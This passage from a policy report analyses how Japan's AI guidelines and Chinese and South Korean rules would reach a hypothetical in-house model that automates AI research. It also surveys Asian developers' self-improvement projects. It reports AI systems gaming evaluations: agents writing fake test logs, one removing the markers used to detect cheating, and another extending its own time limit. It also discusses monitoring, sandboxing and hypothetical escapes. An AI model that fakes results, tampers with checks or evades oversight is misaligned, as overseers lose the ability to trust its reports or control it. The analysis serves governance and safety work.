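The government wants to finalise the bill soon but had not submitted it to the Diet by the time of the Jiji report. If the bill keeps the November definition, the developer would still only have to cooperate over M, but could face orders and penalties over its public services.

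## How far do Japan's guidelines reach into AI development?

The AI Promotion Act obliges M's developer to cooperate with the government, or at least to try, but it does not describe how to develop AI responsibly. Two soft-law documents describe this. The AI Strategic Headquarters adopted a short guideline on 19 December 2025, and two ministries issued the longer AI Guidelines for Business (the Business Guidelines). Most of the short guideline's practical advice is for those who supply AI to others. The Business Guidelines cover a company from the time it starts collecting training data, even if it never offers the model to anyone.

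### The December 2025 guideline

The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters' *Guideline for Ensuring the Appropriateness of Research & Development and Utilization* (2025) addresses the national government, local governments, research institutes, businesses and citizens. The Headquarters expects each group to act voluntarily, at a level that suits its size, its position and the risks of the AI, and the guideline contains no single standard of "appropriateness".

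The opening part sets out principles for everyone, such as safety, transparency and security. They apply to M from the start because they cover research as well as use. The Headquarters also wants risk management to extend from research to use in society, and considers it desirable to combine internal tests with independent external ones.

The guideline's principle on human control is that people make the final decision on the "scope and conditions" of AI use. A research director could meet this principle by deciding once that M may launch any training run below a certain cost, so a researcher would not have to approve each experiment. The guideline does not mention AI that helps to build AI. It has no separate rules for advanced models and only lists an international code for them, discussed below, among the norms that businesses should use.

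The next part gives more specific advice to businesses and research institutes. The English translation refers to businesses that "develop and provide" AI products and services. The Japanese text has only a comma between the two nouns (開発、提供), so the phrase could also mean "develop or provide", as in Article 7 of the Act. On that reading, the advice would apply to the firm while it was still building its chatbot's successor, and M's work would be part of that development. The wording is clearer for research institutes, which the advice covers when they provide the AI they have developed to third parties. If the laboratory is a research institute under the Act, this part does not apply to its six months with M.

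A firm that followed the advice would involve its management in monitoring M's risks from the design stage. It would assess whether criminals could misuse M for cyberattacks or fraud, and use current techniques to prevent unintended behaviour. It would also explain, within reason, where its training data came from. The guideline specifies no test that M would have to pass.

### Who is a developer under the Business Guidelines?

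The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry first issued the Business Guidelines in April 2024, replacing three older documents. Version 1.2 followed on 31 March 2026. The ministries chose soft law partly because legislation can lag behind the technology and detailed duties might obstruct innovation. The guidelines address everyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business, including public bodies, and divide them into those three roles.

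| Role | Definition | Does M's developer have this role? |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | A business that develops AI systems, including one that researches and develops AI | Yes |
| AI provider | A business that builds AI systems into applications, products or business processes and provides them as a service | Not for outsiders, though an internal team could play this part |
| AI business user | A business that uses an AI system or service in its business activities | Yes, when its researchers work with M |

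Under Japan's guidelines, a company or laboratory that builds a model only for itself is therefore a developer. South Korea's AI Basic Act doesn't cover the laboratory because the Act's wording includes the verb "provide", which Japan's definition leaves out.

One company can have several roles, and a department can have its own. If a platform team ran M for the researchers, the team could follow the advice for providers and the researchers the advice for users. A university group is outside the document's main audience, because the ministries treat people at educational and research institutions only as readers who may find it useful.

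### From data preparation to testing

The advice for developers follows the order of the work:

- While preparing data and training, the developer collects data lawfully, handles personal information and copyrighted works properly, considers controls on who can access the data, and checks it for bias.
- While building the system, it aims for good performance even in unexpected conditions, limits risks with techniques such as guardrails, builds in security, defines safe uses and keeps work records so that others can check the process later.
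- After development, it follows new methods of attack, informs those affected about the system's limits and risks, and documents data collection, labelling and algorithms so that a third party can verify them as far as possible.

M's researchers could do all of this in-house, except that some information in the last stage is meant for providers and users. The ministries add that the developer need not disclose everything it documents.

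Loss of control appears in this list only as an example of a risk, involving a connected robot. Under a broader passage that applies to all three roles, people should be able to control an AI system, with regular and objective monitoring where necessary. For M, that could mean a person outside the research team who reviews its logs every week and can cancel its jobs.

Other general advice also fits automated AI research. The ministries recommend keeping logs, within reason, of the development and training processes and the basis for an AI system's decisions. They also say that anyone who uses AI to write programs should consider whether the code is safe and secure. They mention a proposal to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much, by having people work out their own reasons before they approve an AI system's judgement. A researcher who followed it would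 decide why an experiment was worth running before reading M's argument for it. This would slow the work down, and a team in a hurry could skip it without breaking any rule.

### What version 1.2 changed

The update responded largely to AI agents and to physical AI (systems that act in the material world through robots and other machines). According to the ministries' summary, *AI事業者ガイドラインの令和7年度更新内容* (2026), expert group members suggested stating the specific risks each kind of business should address, because actual cases of harm were increasing.

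Version 1.2 defines an agent as an AI system that senses its environment and acts autonomously to achieve particular goals. Partial autonomy is enough, according to a footnote, so M is an agent even if a researcher approves its larger experiments. Several copies of M that divided the research among themselves would be "agentic AI", a broader term for goal-driven systems made up of multiple agents. However, the main volume's advice for developers has no item specifically on agents. The ministries leave practical methods to a separate annex.

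The other large change concerns the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 countries launched in May 2023 under Japan's presidency. It produced guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a more detailed code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced systems. The ministries published version 1.2 with the old and new wording run together, and the changes appear to be these:

| | Version 1.1 (March 2025) | Version 1.2 (March 2026) |
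|---|---|---|
| Who should follow the principles | Businesses dealing with advanced AI systems | Everyone involved with AI |
| Wording on the principles | Businesses should comply with them | Businesses should act in line with them |
| Wording on the code, for developers of advanced systems | Developers should comply with it | It is desirable for developers to consult it |
| The code in the main volume | Short summaries | Much fuller text, including a list of risks to test for |

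The new version's recommendations on advanced AI are therefore more detailed but less firmly worded. Since neither version carries a penalty, M's developer has the same legal freedom as before. The wording could still matter to a customer or a court that wanted to know what the government expected of a careful developer.

### A code that mentions models training other models

The Hiroshima code is for the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models and generative AI. It has no compute threshold, so whether M qualifies depends on how it compares with other models at the time. At the firm, M is stronger than the models on sale, so its developer could hardly deny that it is advanced.

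Under the code's first item, developers identify, assess and reduce risks throughout development. They test each system in secure environments and at several points in its life, especially before deploying it and placing it on the market. The listed risks include help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, and models copying themselves or training other models.

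That last risk is closer to M's work than anything else in Japan's guidelines. If M launches its successor's training run, it is training another model in an ordinary sense. If M only writes the training data and a researcher starts the run, the developer could argue that a person is doing the training. The code does not settle this or describe a suitable test. A developer that took the item seriously might check whether M starts runs without permission and whether its data passes on unwanted behaviour, as Dubiński and colleagues' number sequences did.

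Most of the code's 11 items do not depend on a public launch.

| Item | While M stays in-house |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify, assess and reduce risks | Applies throughout development |
| 2. Watch for weaknesses, incidents and misuse after deployment | Applies if in-house use is deployment |
| 3. Publish reports on capabilities and limits | Mainly applies when the developer announces or releases M |
| 4. Share information about risks and incidents | Applies where appropriate |
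| 5. Adopt and disclose risk management policies | Applies to the developer as an organisation |
| 6. Protect model weights, algorithms, servers and data | Applies as soon as there is something to protect |
| 7. Help people to recognise AI-generated content | Matters little before M has outside users |
| 8–10. Support safety research, work on global problems and technical standards | General aims that do not depend on M |
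| 11. Protect personal data and intellectual property | Applies to the training data |

It is unclear whether "deployment" includes in-house use. The code lists it separately from placement on the market, which suggests that a company can deploy a system before selling it. On this reading, the developer deploys M when its researchers start to rely on it, and should have tested it by then. The developer could argue that deployment means giving outside users access to a system. Even so, the first item would require testing during development, so the developer could not postpone all tests until launch.

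The code's provision on information sharing comes closest to a duty to tell the government about M. Developers should share evaluation reports and information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards with public authorities "as necessary", while protecting trade secrets. If M deceived its testers, a developer that followed the code would have good reason to tell an authority, but the developer decides when sharing is necessary.

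The code's security provisions are particularly important for an unreleased model because they call for restricted access to weights and a programme to detect insider threats. The drafters probably had employees in mind, but M also works inside the company's systems and may have access to its own weights and its successor's. A developer could apply the same controls to M, for example by giving it passwords that expire after each task.

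### Voluntary reports to the OECD

In December 2024, the G7 agreed on a framework for developers to report how they apply the code. The framework has operated with the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, since February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire based on the code, and the OECD publishes their answers on its website. The ministries encourage developers of advanced systems to take part, and say that AI providers can also answer most of the questions.

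Twenty-four organisations had filed by December 2025 and 25 by March 2026, including nine Japanese companies. The ministries do not name the nine in the Business Guidelines or give separate figures for Chinese or South Korean developers. Some participants reported benefits such as better cooperation between teams and a way to compare their practices with an international standard.

For M, the value of a report would depend on how openly the developer answered. The developer could explain how it tests models before its own researchers use them, who has access to the weights and what it does when an agent misbehaves, or it could describe its testing in general terms and never mention M. Nobody can fine it for the vaguer answer, and an outsider would have difficulty noticing the omission. Published reports are therefore more useful for comparing companies' stated policies than for finding internal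 research models.

### Does the Japan AI Safety Institute test unreleased models?

Ten ministries and five government-affiliated organisations set up the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) in February 2024. J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) says the institute supports the government's safety work, collects information and takes part in international efforts. The factsheet does not list testing unreleased models among the institute's functions.

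J-AISI mainly helps companies run their own tests. It has published one guide on what to evaluate and another on red teaming, and has released an evaluation tool. M's developer could use all three before giving M access to the research cluster, without telling J-AISI.

The institute also has agreements with two American developers. J-AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025) announced an agreement with Anthropic to exchange information on how companies can evaluate their models' capabilities, limits and risks. J-AISI's *米OpenAI社とMOCを締結しました。* (2026) describes an agreement with OpenAI that provides for similar exchanges and adds cybersecurity. Neither agreement's summary mentions access to unreleased models. J-AISI held its first joint technical workshop with its South Korean counterpart on 8 and 9 October 2026. About 30 people took part, and the Korean side presented its work on red teaming,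 according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合* (2026).

Japan has obtained access to at least one restricted model, but for cyber defence. Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic's Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reported in June that the government and some financial institutions could use Claude Mythos, which is good at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic had introduced the model in April, so this was not a check before release. The case still shows that a developer may share a powerful model with the government when both benefit. A laboratory in Japan could offer J-AISI access to M in the same way, but J-AISI does not appear to have publicly reported testing any company's internal research model.

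### How the guidelines can gain practical force

In *日本の AI 法制*, One Asia Lawyers warns companies that the Act's lack of penalties does not mean they can do nothing. In the firm's view, the December guideline and the Business Guidelines fill the gaps in the law and set practical standards of conduct.

Government purchasing is one way this can happen. In May 2025 the government adopted a guideline, based partly on the Business Guidelines, for officials who buy and use generative AI. According to J-AISI's factsheet, it covers risks, quality and value for money. If a ministry wanted to buy the firm's chatbot, officials might ask how the firm had trained and tested it. Their questions could extend to M if M had generated some of the chatbot's training data.

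Parties to a private contract can make voluntary advice binding on each other. The Business Guidelines recommend using contracts to settle who is responsible for what. A bank that bought the chatbot could require the firm to keep traceable records of its training data. If the firm then could not tell which examples M had written, it might owe the bank compensation, even though no official could fine it.

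Of these routes, only negligence claims could easily affect the laboratory as well. A study group under the economy ministry has drafted a guide on how existing liability law applies to AI. According to J-AISI's factsheet, the guide uses hypothetical cases to explain which facts make a party more or less likely to be liable, but courts remain free to disagree.

Suppose M left the research cluster and disrupted a hospital's computers. The hospital could cite the Business Guidelines as evidence that a careful developer would have tested M, restricted its access and monitored it. The developer would reply that the guidelines are voluntary and that the ministries now only call it desirable to consult the Hiroshima code. A court might accept that and still find that the developer knew about the risk, since the code lists interference with critical infrastructure.

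A fault that M passed to its successor would be harder to prove. An injured customer would have to trace the harm from the successor's behaviour back to M's data or code, and the developer would hold nearly all the evidence. In the Business Guidelines, the ministries advise companies to consider the importance of logs for proving liability when they decide what to record and how long to keep it. If M damaged only its own developer's experiments, no outsider would have a claim.

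There is little public evidence of how closely companies follow either document. The ministries surveyed businesses about the Business Guidelines before the latest update. By December 2025, the secretariat of one expert group had put obstacles to using the guidelines and ways to encourage their use on its agenda in *AI事業者ガイドライン更新に向けた論点* (2025). Experts were also concerned that the guidelines were growing longer while local governments and small businesses were only beginning to work on AI governance. The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) reports that a draft handbook and support tools such as a chatbot were under consideration to make the guidelines easier to use.

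The government is also promoting the December guideline through industry bodies. In March 2026, for example, the health ministry asked the Japan Hospital Association to tell its members about it. Such notices may reach thousands of organisations that use AI, but few of them train models. The promotion also gives no evidence of what the few large developers do with models like M.

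## How are Asian developers using AI in their own research?

Chinese developers have described AI agents that run experiments, build training tasks and write the low-level code that models run on. In the best-documented cases, people still set the goals and approve the riskier changes. In Japan, research systems from the Tokyo company Sakana AI altered their own code, and one of them cheated on an evaluation. Most of the figures below come from the developers.

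### Models that help to train other models

An early example comes from DeepSeek, which released its model V3 in December 2024 and its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to the V3 technical report, DeepSeek used an internal version of R1 to generate training examples for V3 in mathematics, programming contests and logic. DeepSeek found the examples accurate but too long and badly formatted, so it trained further models to produce cleaner ones and filtered the results.

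MiniMax estimates that its M2.7 model can handle 30% to 50% of a research workflow when working with people. It also let M2.7 work alone on a narrower task: improving a model's programming ability by changing its scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. For more than 100 rounds, M2.7 studied failures, planned a change, edited the scaffold's code, ran tests and decided whether to keep the change. It found better settings for generating text, wrote more specific working instructions and added a check for endless loops.

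MiniMax reports a 30% improvement on its internal tests. Outsiders can't check this figure, and a system that keeps whichever changes raise its test score will partly adapt to those tests. The improvement came from changes to the scaffold and settings, not from retraining the model.

In its other test, the company entered M2.7 in 22 machine learning competitions from a public OpenAI benchmark, in three 24-hour trials. M2.7 won medals in 66.6% of them on average, compared with 75.7% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 71.2% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Each competition can be run on a single graphics card and has a clear score, so the result shows that M2.7 can improve small models by trial and error. That is much easier than deciding how to train its own successor.

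Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, used AI agents to produce training tasks for GLM-5.3, its flagship model of August 2026. According to SiliconANGLE, the agents built practice environments modelled on real software projects and wrote programming exercises. A separate "judge agent" checked that each exercise was solvable before GLM-5.3 trained on it. Z.ai also automated some of the reward signals, the scores that guide a model during training.

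These tasks may have contributed a great deal to GLM-5.3's gains. Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training, the training that follows learning from the main body of text, because both versions use the same base model. In its *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), Z.ai reports that one month of extra post-training raised the completion rate on its own coding test by more than 50%. But that month also included more reinforcement learning, so the figure does not show how much the agents' tasks contributed.

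### AI-written code for training and running models

Z.ai used an "infra agent" powered by GLM-5.3 to help prepare a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, to run on more than 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips. 华尔街见闻's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* reports a September 2026 account by Z.ai's chief scientist, Tang Jie. According to Tang, moving from a first run on the chips to carrying all customer traffic took two weeks, and the system's throughput (the work it can handle in a given time) rose to 3.2 times its starting level.

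The main difficulty was finding out why something had become slower. A warning that throughput has dropped by 20% does not tell an agent which part is at fault. Z.ai's engineers therefore built tools with which the agent could check a single calculation, see where the system was spending its time and compare two options under the same conditions. The agent used them to solve three problems:

- It traced rounding errors that grew with the length of the text. The fix is now part of Flash Linear Attention, an open-source project.
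- It found a data transfer that was not running alongside other work as intended. The fix cut the extra time from more than 30% to less than 1%.
- It reorganised a kernel (a small program that performs one calculation on a chip) that was repeating the same step four times. The kernel became 1.71 times as fast.

Accounts differ on how much of the work the agent did. Yicai's *智谱创始人唐杰：递归式自我改进最小循环已出现* (2026) reports that it did most of it. *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an October 2026 survey by the Chinese technology site 雷峰网, says the agent took over the whole job. Z.ai's stock exchange filing says only that the agent "assisted engineers" and that the time needed to develop operators, the basic calculations of a model, fell by half. The filing is probably the most reliable account, since a listed company has more to lose from exaggerating in a filing than on social media.

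People set the goals, built the feedback tools and reviewed every high-risk change, so the 3.2-fold gain combines their work with the agent's. The agent also improved the system that runs models, not the one that trains them. That still helps research because developers run models in large numbers to generate training data and to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning. Tang wrote that Z.ai was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed, according to 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026).

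According to 雷峰网, ModelBest, a smaller Chinese developer, used AI to write ForgeTrain, a framework for training large models, from scratch. ForgeTrain matched the baseline speed of Nvidia's Megatron-LM after eight hours and overtook it within two and a half days. The survey estimates that three to five leading engineers would need at least six months for the same job. However, ModelBest started the project in May 2026 and announced the result in late September, so the eight hours probably exclude much of the time people spent preparing the environment and the tests.

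ModelBest's second system, ForgeKernel, came first in Huawei's and Nvidia's official kernel rankings. On one Huawei chip, its speed-up was 1.6 to 5 times the runner-up's. These rankings are better evidence than an internal test because ModelBest competes with others on the same tasks. But they measure only speed on well-defined calculations, and ModelBest's engineers write the standards the AI has to meet and the evaluations it has to pass.

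Moonshot AI uses an agent that detects when a training run has become unstable, chooses the closest match among 26 response plans from past incidents, and returns the run to an earlier state, 雷峰网 reports. Engineers used to get up at night to do this by hand. The agent's freedom seems limited, since it selects from known responses, but it can intervene in a live run without waiting for a person.

DeepSeek has published work on the infrastructure such research needs. With Tsinghua University, it built DSec, a cluster that can create about three million sandboxes a day. 雷峰网 presents this as a cycle in which agents build environments that train better agents. The capacity figure alone does not show this, because it measures how many trials DeepSeek can run, not how many of them an agent designed.

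### Searching for better designs

University researchers have automated the search for new model designs. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery* (2025), by Liu, Nan and colleagues in a group led from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes a system that proposed changes to a model's architecture, wrote the code, trained test models and analysed the results. The researchers chose the starting design and the scoring method. The system ran 1,773 experiments using 20,000 hours of graphics-card time and produced 106 designs that the researchers call state of the art. All 106 use linear attention, a family of designs meant to reduce the computation needed to process long texts. The test models were small, and a design that works well in a small model may lose its advantage in one of M's size.

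HarnessPro, a later project from Tsinghua and Z.ai, improves the software around a model instead. One agent looks for bottlenecks, another writes test cases, and others change the code to achieve either accuracy or low cost. According to 雷峰网, the pass rate on difficult programming tasks rose while the cost per task fell by 53%. The agents never saw the correct answers, so they are less likely to have raised the score by copying.

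Some of this automation has little to do with frontier models. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026) mentions that the video company Kuaishou uses a system called AgentX to propose changes, write the code and help run live comparisons of old and new versions. These comparisons affect Kuaishou's users directly, unlike M's work on a research cluster.

### Sakana AI and systems that changed their own code

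Sakana AI's first large project, the AI Scientist, showed how an agent can get around a limit without being told to. Lu, Lu and colleagues presented the system in a 2024 paper of the same name. People gave it starting code in three research areas. It then came up with ideas for small machine learning experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted papers about the results for less than $15 per paper.

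When experiments took too long, the system tried to extend the time limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it wrote a script that kept restarting itself until a person had to step in. The time limit was in a file the system was allowed to edit, so it didn't have to bypass any protection. The episodes are better evidence of careless design than of an attempt to escape, but a similar mistake on a large research cluster could be expensive. The researchers recommended running the system in a strict sandbox.

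A second version, in 2025, no longer needed the starting code. With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers written by the system to a workshop at a leading machine learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana then withdrew it as planned. People had chosen which papers to submit, so the result does not show how good the system's average paper was.

In 2025, Zhang, Hu and colleagues presented the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system designed to change its own code. Sakana built it with researchers at the University of British Columbia. It starts with one coding agent, which edits its own program to create a new version. The system tests the new version on programming tasks, adds it to an archive if it works, and picks a version from the archive to edit next. It keeps some weaker versions because one of them may lead to a better design later.

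After 80 rounds, the system solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a public test of fixing real software faults, up from 20% at the start. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, its score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The researchers also tested versions without self-editing or without the archive, and both did worse than the full system, which makes the result more convincing than a single before-and-after figure. However, the system improved only the tools and instructions around its language model, which came from Anthropic and did not change.

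In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. Some agents had written fake logs that made it look as though they had run and passed tests. One version then removed the markers that the researchers used to detect these false claims, although they had told it not to. It got a perfect score without solving the problem. Huxiu's *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (2026) discusses this case alongside other self-improvement projects that produced false speed-ups or increasingly unreliable training labels. It concludes that hidden tests and private scoring work better against cheating than instructions in a prompt.

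The researchers ran the system in a sandbox with people watching, and they could discover the deception because they had kept a record of every change. The final score alone would have looked like a success, so a developer that used M in the same way would need similar records.

### Training data in South Korea

In August 2025, the South Korean government chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, for its foundation model programme. Upstage has reported automating one part of AI research, the production of training data. In its technical report on Solar Open (2026), a 102-billion-parameter model, the company wrote that it had synthesised 4.5 trillion tokens because much less text is available in Korean than in English. The whole training plan covered about 20 trillion tokens.

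Synthetic data on this scale can strongly influence a model, but producing it may involve little autonomy if people write the instructions and a model only generates millions of examples. The figure does not show whether agents plan or run experiments at Upstage, and it cannot be used to rank South Korean developers against Chinese ones. It is still uncertain how far LG, Naver and SK Telecom have automated their research.

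### How far behind the American developers are they?

The gap between released Chinese and American models was small in August 2026. *GLM-5.3*, a commentary in the specialist newsletter Interconnects, placed Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more or less at the frontier on benchmarks for coding agents. On some of them it scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In Z.ai's filing, GLM-5.3 was ahead of both on one cybersecurity test and behind both on another. The commentary adds that GLM-5.3 is probably a narrower model than its American rivals. American companies have since released newer models, so the August comparison may understate the gap at the end of the year.

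The gap between American and Chinese companies' internal models is probably larger than the gap between their public ones. Interconnects says OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models in-house than Z.ai and Moonshot do, because the American companies take months to release a model and the Chinese ones take days. This is an informed guess by an outsider. If it is right, public benchmarks are a poor guide to how much each company can automate its research, since researchers would use the best model they have, whether or not it has been released.

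Chinese and American developers have no common measure of automated research. MiniMax estimates the share of a workflow that is automated, Anthropic counts the code it merges, and OpenAI compares agents' workdays with human ones. OpenAI also has an internal index of how well a model can help to improve AI, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 41.7%. Zhao Zhimin, who wrote the survey that Huxiu published in September, notes that OpenAI has not released the full tasks, their weights or the formula. Therefore, a Chinese developer could not calculate a comparable score.

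Tests of single skills give a rough idea of how much a model could help with AI research. In Z.ai's own comparison on a benchmark for optimising code for graphics chips, GLM-5.1 made the code 3.6 times as fast and Claude Opus 4.6 made it 4.2 times as fast, according to The Decoder. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5, reached only 2.6 times and stopped improving much earlier. This suggests Z.ai was catching up quickly in this skill, although GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 are now old.

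*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a report by Chinese researchers at leading universities and technology companies, sets out a five-level scale for AI self-improvement (CNA, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, 2026). According to 雷峰网, its 35 authors include people at ByteDance and SenseTime, and it places most systems at leading companies worldwide between the first and second levels. If that is right, American and Chinese companies are at a similar early stage, even if the Americans have better models.

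M2.7 launches reinforcement learning experiments that change a model's weights, although researchers still join in the critical decisions. 雷峰网's conclusion that no Chinese developer yet dares to let AI rewrite a model's weights is therefore true only in a narrow sense. It is more useful to ask who decides what to train and whether the result is good enough. Zhao found no public evidence that the process had become recursive, meaning that an improved system was also better at making the next improvement.

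Several Chinese developers want to go further. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads the development of Xiaomi's MiMo model, told policymakers and investors in March 2026 that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year. Z.ai has committed money to the idea. Its September fundraising round should bring in about HK$39.3 billion after costs, according to 华尔街见闻's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0*. About 60% of that is for the next GLM model, for a "fully self-training" system and for the computing power for both.

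Under Z.ai's definition, each new model would train in environments built by the previous one. Models would also generate and check much of the training data, with people still checking samples, and help to improve the systems they run on. This is almost exactly what M does for its successor, but for Z.ai it is a planned use of funds and not yet a result. Tang has said that the hardest part is for a model to judge reliably when to stop, when to correct itself and how good its own training results are. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that by November Tang was also describing self-improvement as a source of new risks for human oversight.

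### How long do models stay in-house?

Known dates suggest weeks, not the six months that OpenAI kept GPT-4 or that M spends in the laboratory.

| Model | Known to exist in-house | Release | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, internal version | By late December 2024 | January 2025 | At least three weeks |
| GLM-5 | Base model finished in January 2026 | 11 February 2026 | 11 to 41 days |
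| MiniMax M2.7 | Before release, date unknown | 18 March 2026 | Unknown |
| GLM-5.3 | Date unknown | 14 August 2026, weights planned two weeks later | Probably days after training |

The date for GLM-5's base model comes from Tang's remarks to investors in 每经网's *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (2026), and the release date comes from Interconnects. A base model needs post-training before it can work well as an agent, so GLM-5 was probably useful to researchers for only part of the time between those dates. CnTechPost's *MiniMax releases next-gen AI model M2.7 with self-evolution capabilities* (2026) gives M2.7's release date. An internal version had already built the research agent's supporting software by then, but MiniMax does not say when that work began.

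The entry for GLM-5.3 relies on an estimate by Interconnects. The estimate fits Z.ai's pace, since the company released GLM-5.2 on 22 June and GLM-5.3 on 14 August, only 53 days later, after a month of extra post-training. GLM-5.3's infrastructure agent worked on the Flash version for two weeks. If that work began before 14 August, GLM-5.3 was still an internal research model at that point. If it began later, customers could already use the same model.

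Developers can also release a model in stages. Before officially launching GLM-5.3-Flash, Z.ai offered it anonymously as Ox-Alpha on two developer platforms, where it processed more than 62 trillion tokens in six days. Outsiders were already using the model, so it was no longer an internal research model.

A short wait before release limits how long a model is used only in-house, but not how much it contributes to the next one, because researchers can keep using it after launch. The next internal version may be ready within weeks. Short intervals also leave little time for testing. Z.ai acknowledges in its model card that GLM-5.3's cybersecurity ability "developed faster than we expected" as post-training grew, so its staff were working with a model whose dangerous skills they had not fully foreseen.

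### What do the companies publish about in-house safeguards?

Z.ai's most specific statement is that people review each high-risk change the infra agent makes. The accounts in 华尔街见闻 and 凤凰网 do not explain which changes count as high-risk, who reviews them or whether the agent can act before the review is finished. A change to a live system serving millions of people might count as high-risk while a small change to the code that generates training data might not, even though the small change could affect the next model more.

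Z.ai has published more about protecting outsiders. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Selected security partners tested the model first. Interconnects reported that Z.ai screens requests on its own platform and monitors the model's written reasoning. The company could use the same monitoring on its researchers' agents, but the announcement concerns customers.

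MiniMax's post on M2.7 explains when researchers take part and how the model decides whether to keep a change. It describes no limits on which internal systems M2.7 could access, no test for sabotage and no independent review of the 100 rounds M2.7 ran alone. MiniMax may still have such measures, since companies don't normally publish their security rules in product announcements. The voluntary commitments that Chinese developers signed in 2024 also don't show what any one company does with its internal agents.

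Some engineering choices also make research safer, whether or not that was their purpose. DeepSeek's DSec offers four levels of isolation, from simple function calls to complete virtual machines, and its open-source agent software can undo a faulty change. Moonshot moved its agents into small virtual machines because ordinary containers kept crashing under the load. Virtual machines usually also make it harder for an agent to reach the host computer, but how much harder depends on the agent's network access and passwords.

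Sakana has been the most open about failures, publishing both the edited time limit and the removed markers, along with its precautions. Outsiders know of few such episodes at the large Chinese developers, but this does not show that their agents behave better, since a company that found similar behaviour would have commercial reasons to keep it private.

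## What could each government learn or require while the work stays in-house?

In all three countries, M's developer could probably finish six months of research before any authority had a clear right to learn that M exists. The main exception is in China, where the Cybersecurity Law requires a report of a serious incident that endangers a network. In South Korea, whether an authority has that right depends on a disputed reading of the AI Basic Act. In Japan, officials can ask questions but cannot force the developer to answer.

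### M at five moments

The table applies to the firm. "Tell" means the firm must inform an authority, "ask" means an authority may seek information, and "stop" means an authority may order the firm to halt or correct something.

| Moment | China | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Tell: disputed. Ask: binding, on network security. Stop: disputed. | Tell: no. Ask: no. Stop: no. | Tell: no. Ask: binding duty to cooperate, no penalty. Stop: no. |
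| End of training | No change | Tell, ask and stop: disputed | Tell: soft law. Ask and stop: no change. |
| First in-house use | No change, unless M needs a new ethics review | No change, with a soft-law deadline for filing | No change |
| Serious incident | Tell: binding, if it endangers a network. Ask: binding. Stop: binding, to fix the security fault. | Tell: disputed duty, soft-law deadlines. Ask and stop: disputed. | No change |
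| Release | Tell, ask and stop: binding for most public chatbots | Tell, ask and stop: binding, if M meets the three conditions | No change under the law in force |

The table leaves out data protection law. *Understanding Japan's AI Promotion Act*, by the privacy think tank FPF, notes that Japan and South Korea have national data protection laws that apply to AI, and China has one too. A privacy regulator could therefore ask about personal information in M's training data at any of the five moments.

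The Chinese entries for "tell" and "stop" at the start of training are disputed because they depend on whether M is on the list for expert ethics review. If it is, officials would see the project and an outside panel could refuse it. Otherwise, the only document the state regularly receives is the yearly report from the firm's own ethics committee, which might arrive after M's six months are over.

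South Korea's safety duty cannot apply on the first day, because M has not yet used any training compute. On a cluster that performs 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations per second, M crosses the threshold after

10^26 ÷ (1.2 × 10^19) ≈ 8.3 × 10^6 seconds,

or about 96 days, some 19 days before training ends. MSIT would not notice, since nobody has to announce that a run has passed 10^26 operations. The later entries are disputed because it is unclear whether the duty covers models that the firm keeps to itself. For the laboratory, every Korean entry before release is "no".

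The end of training changes little in the other two countries. In Japan, the developer would have evaluation results by then, and the Hiroshima code encourages developers to share these with authorities when they think it necessary.

The first day of in-house use matters most for automated AI research, yet no rule in the three countries takes effect because a company starts using its own model. Such a rule would be hard to apply. Kwon and Casper point out that internal systems have no customers who need a stable version, so a company can keep fine-tuning them and connecting them to other systems. An assessment of M made on its first day of use might be out of date a month later.

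If M stole a password and altered another team's training run, this would probably be a reportable cybersecurity incident in China. In South Korea the harm would probably be too small to report, even if the reporting duty covers M. For a more serious incident, MSIT's guidance would give the firm 24 hours to report. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and California's SB 53 allows 15 days, according to Kwon and Casper. South Korea's deadline is therefore the shortest of the three on paper, though its legal basis is weaker. Japan has no equivalent reporting duty for M.

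A power to order corrections is also narrower than a power to stop the research. M could probably keep working on its successor while the firm repaired its password system or completed an overdue risk assessment.

The binding duties at release in China and South Korea, and those in Japan's planned amendment, come too late to affect M's six months of work.

### Party and state influence in China

China's government can put pressure on AI developers without using AI rules. In a paper on Chinese AI policy since DeepSeek-R1, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that leaders have invited prominent AI developers to high-level party meetings. Officials could ask about unreleased models there, and a founder would find it hard to refuse.

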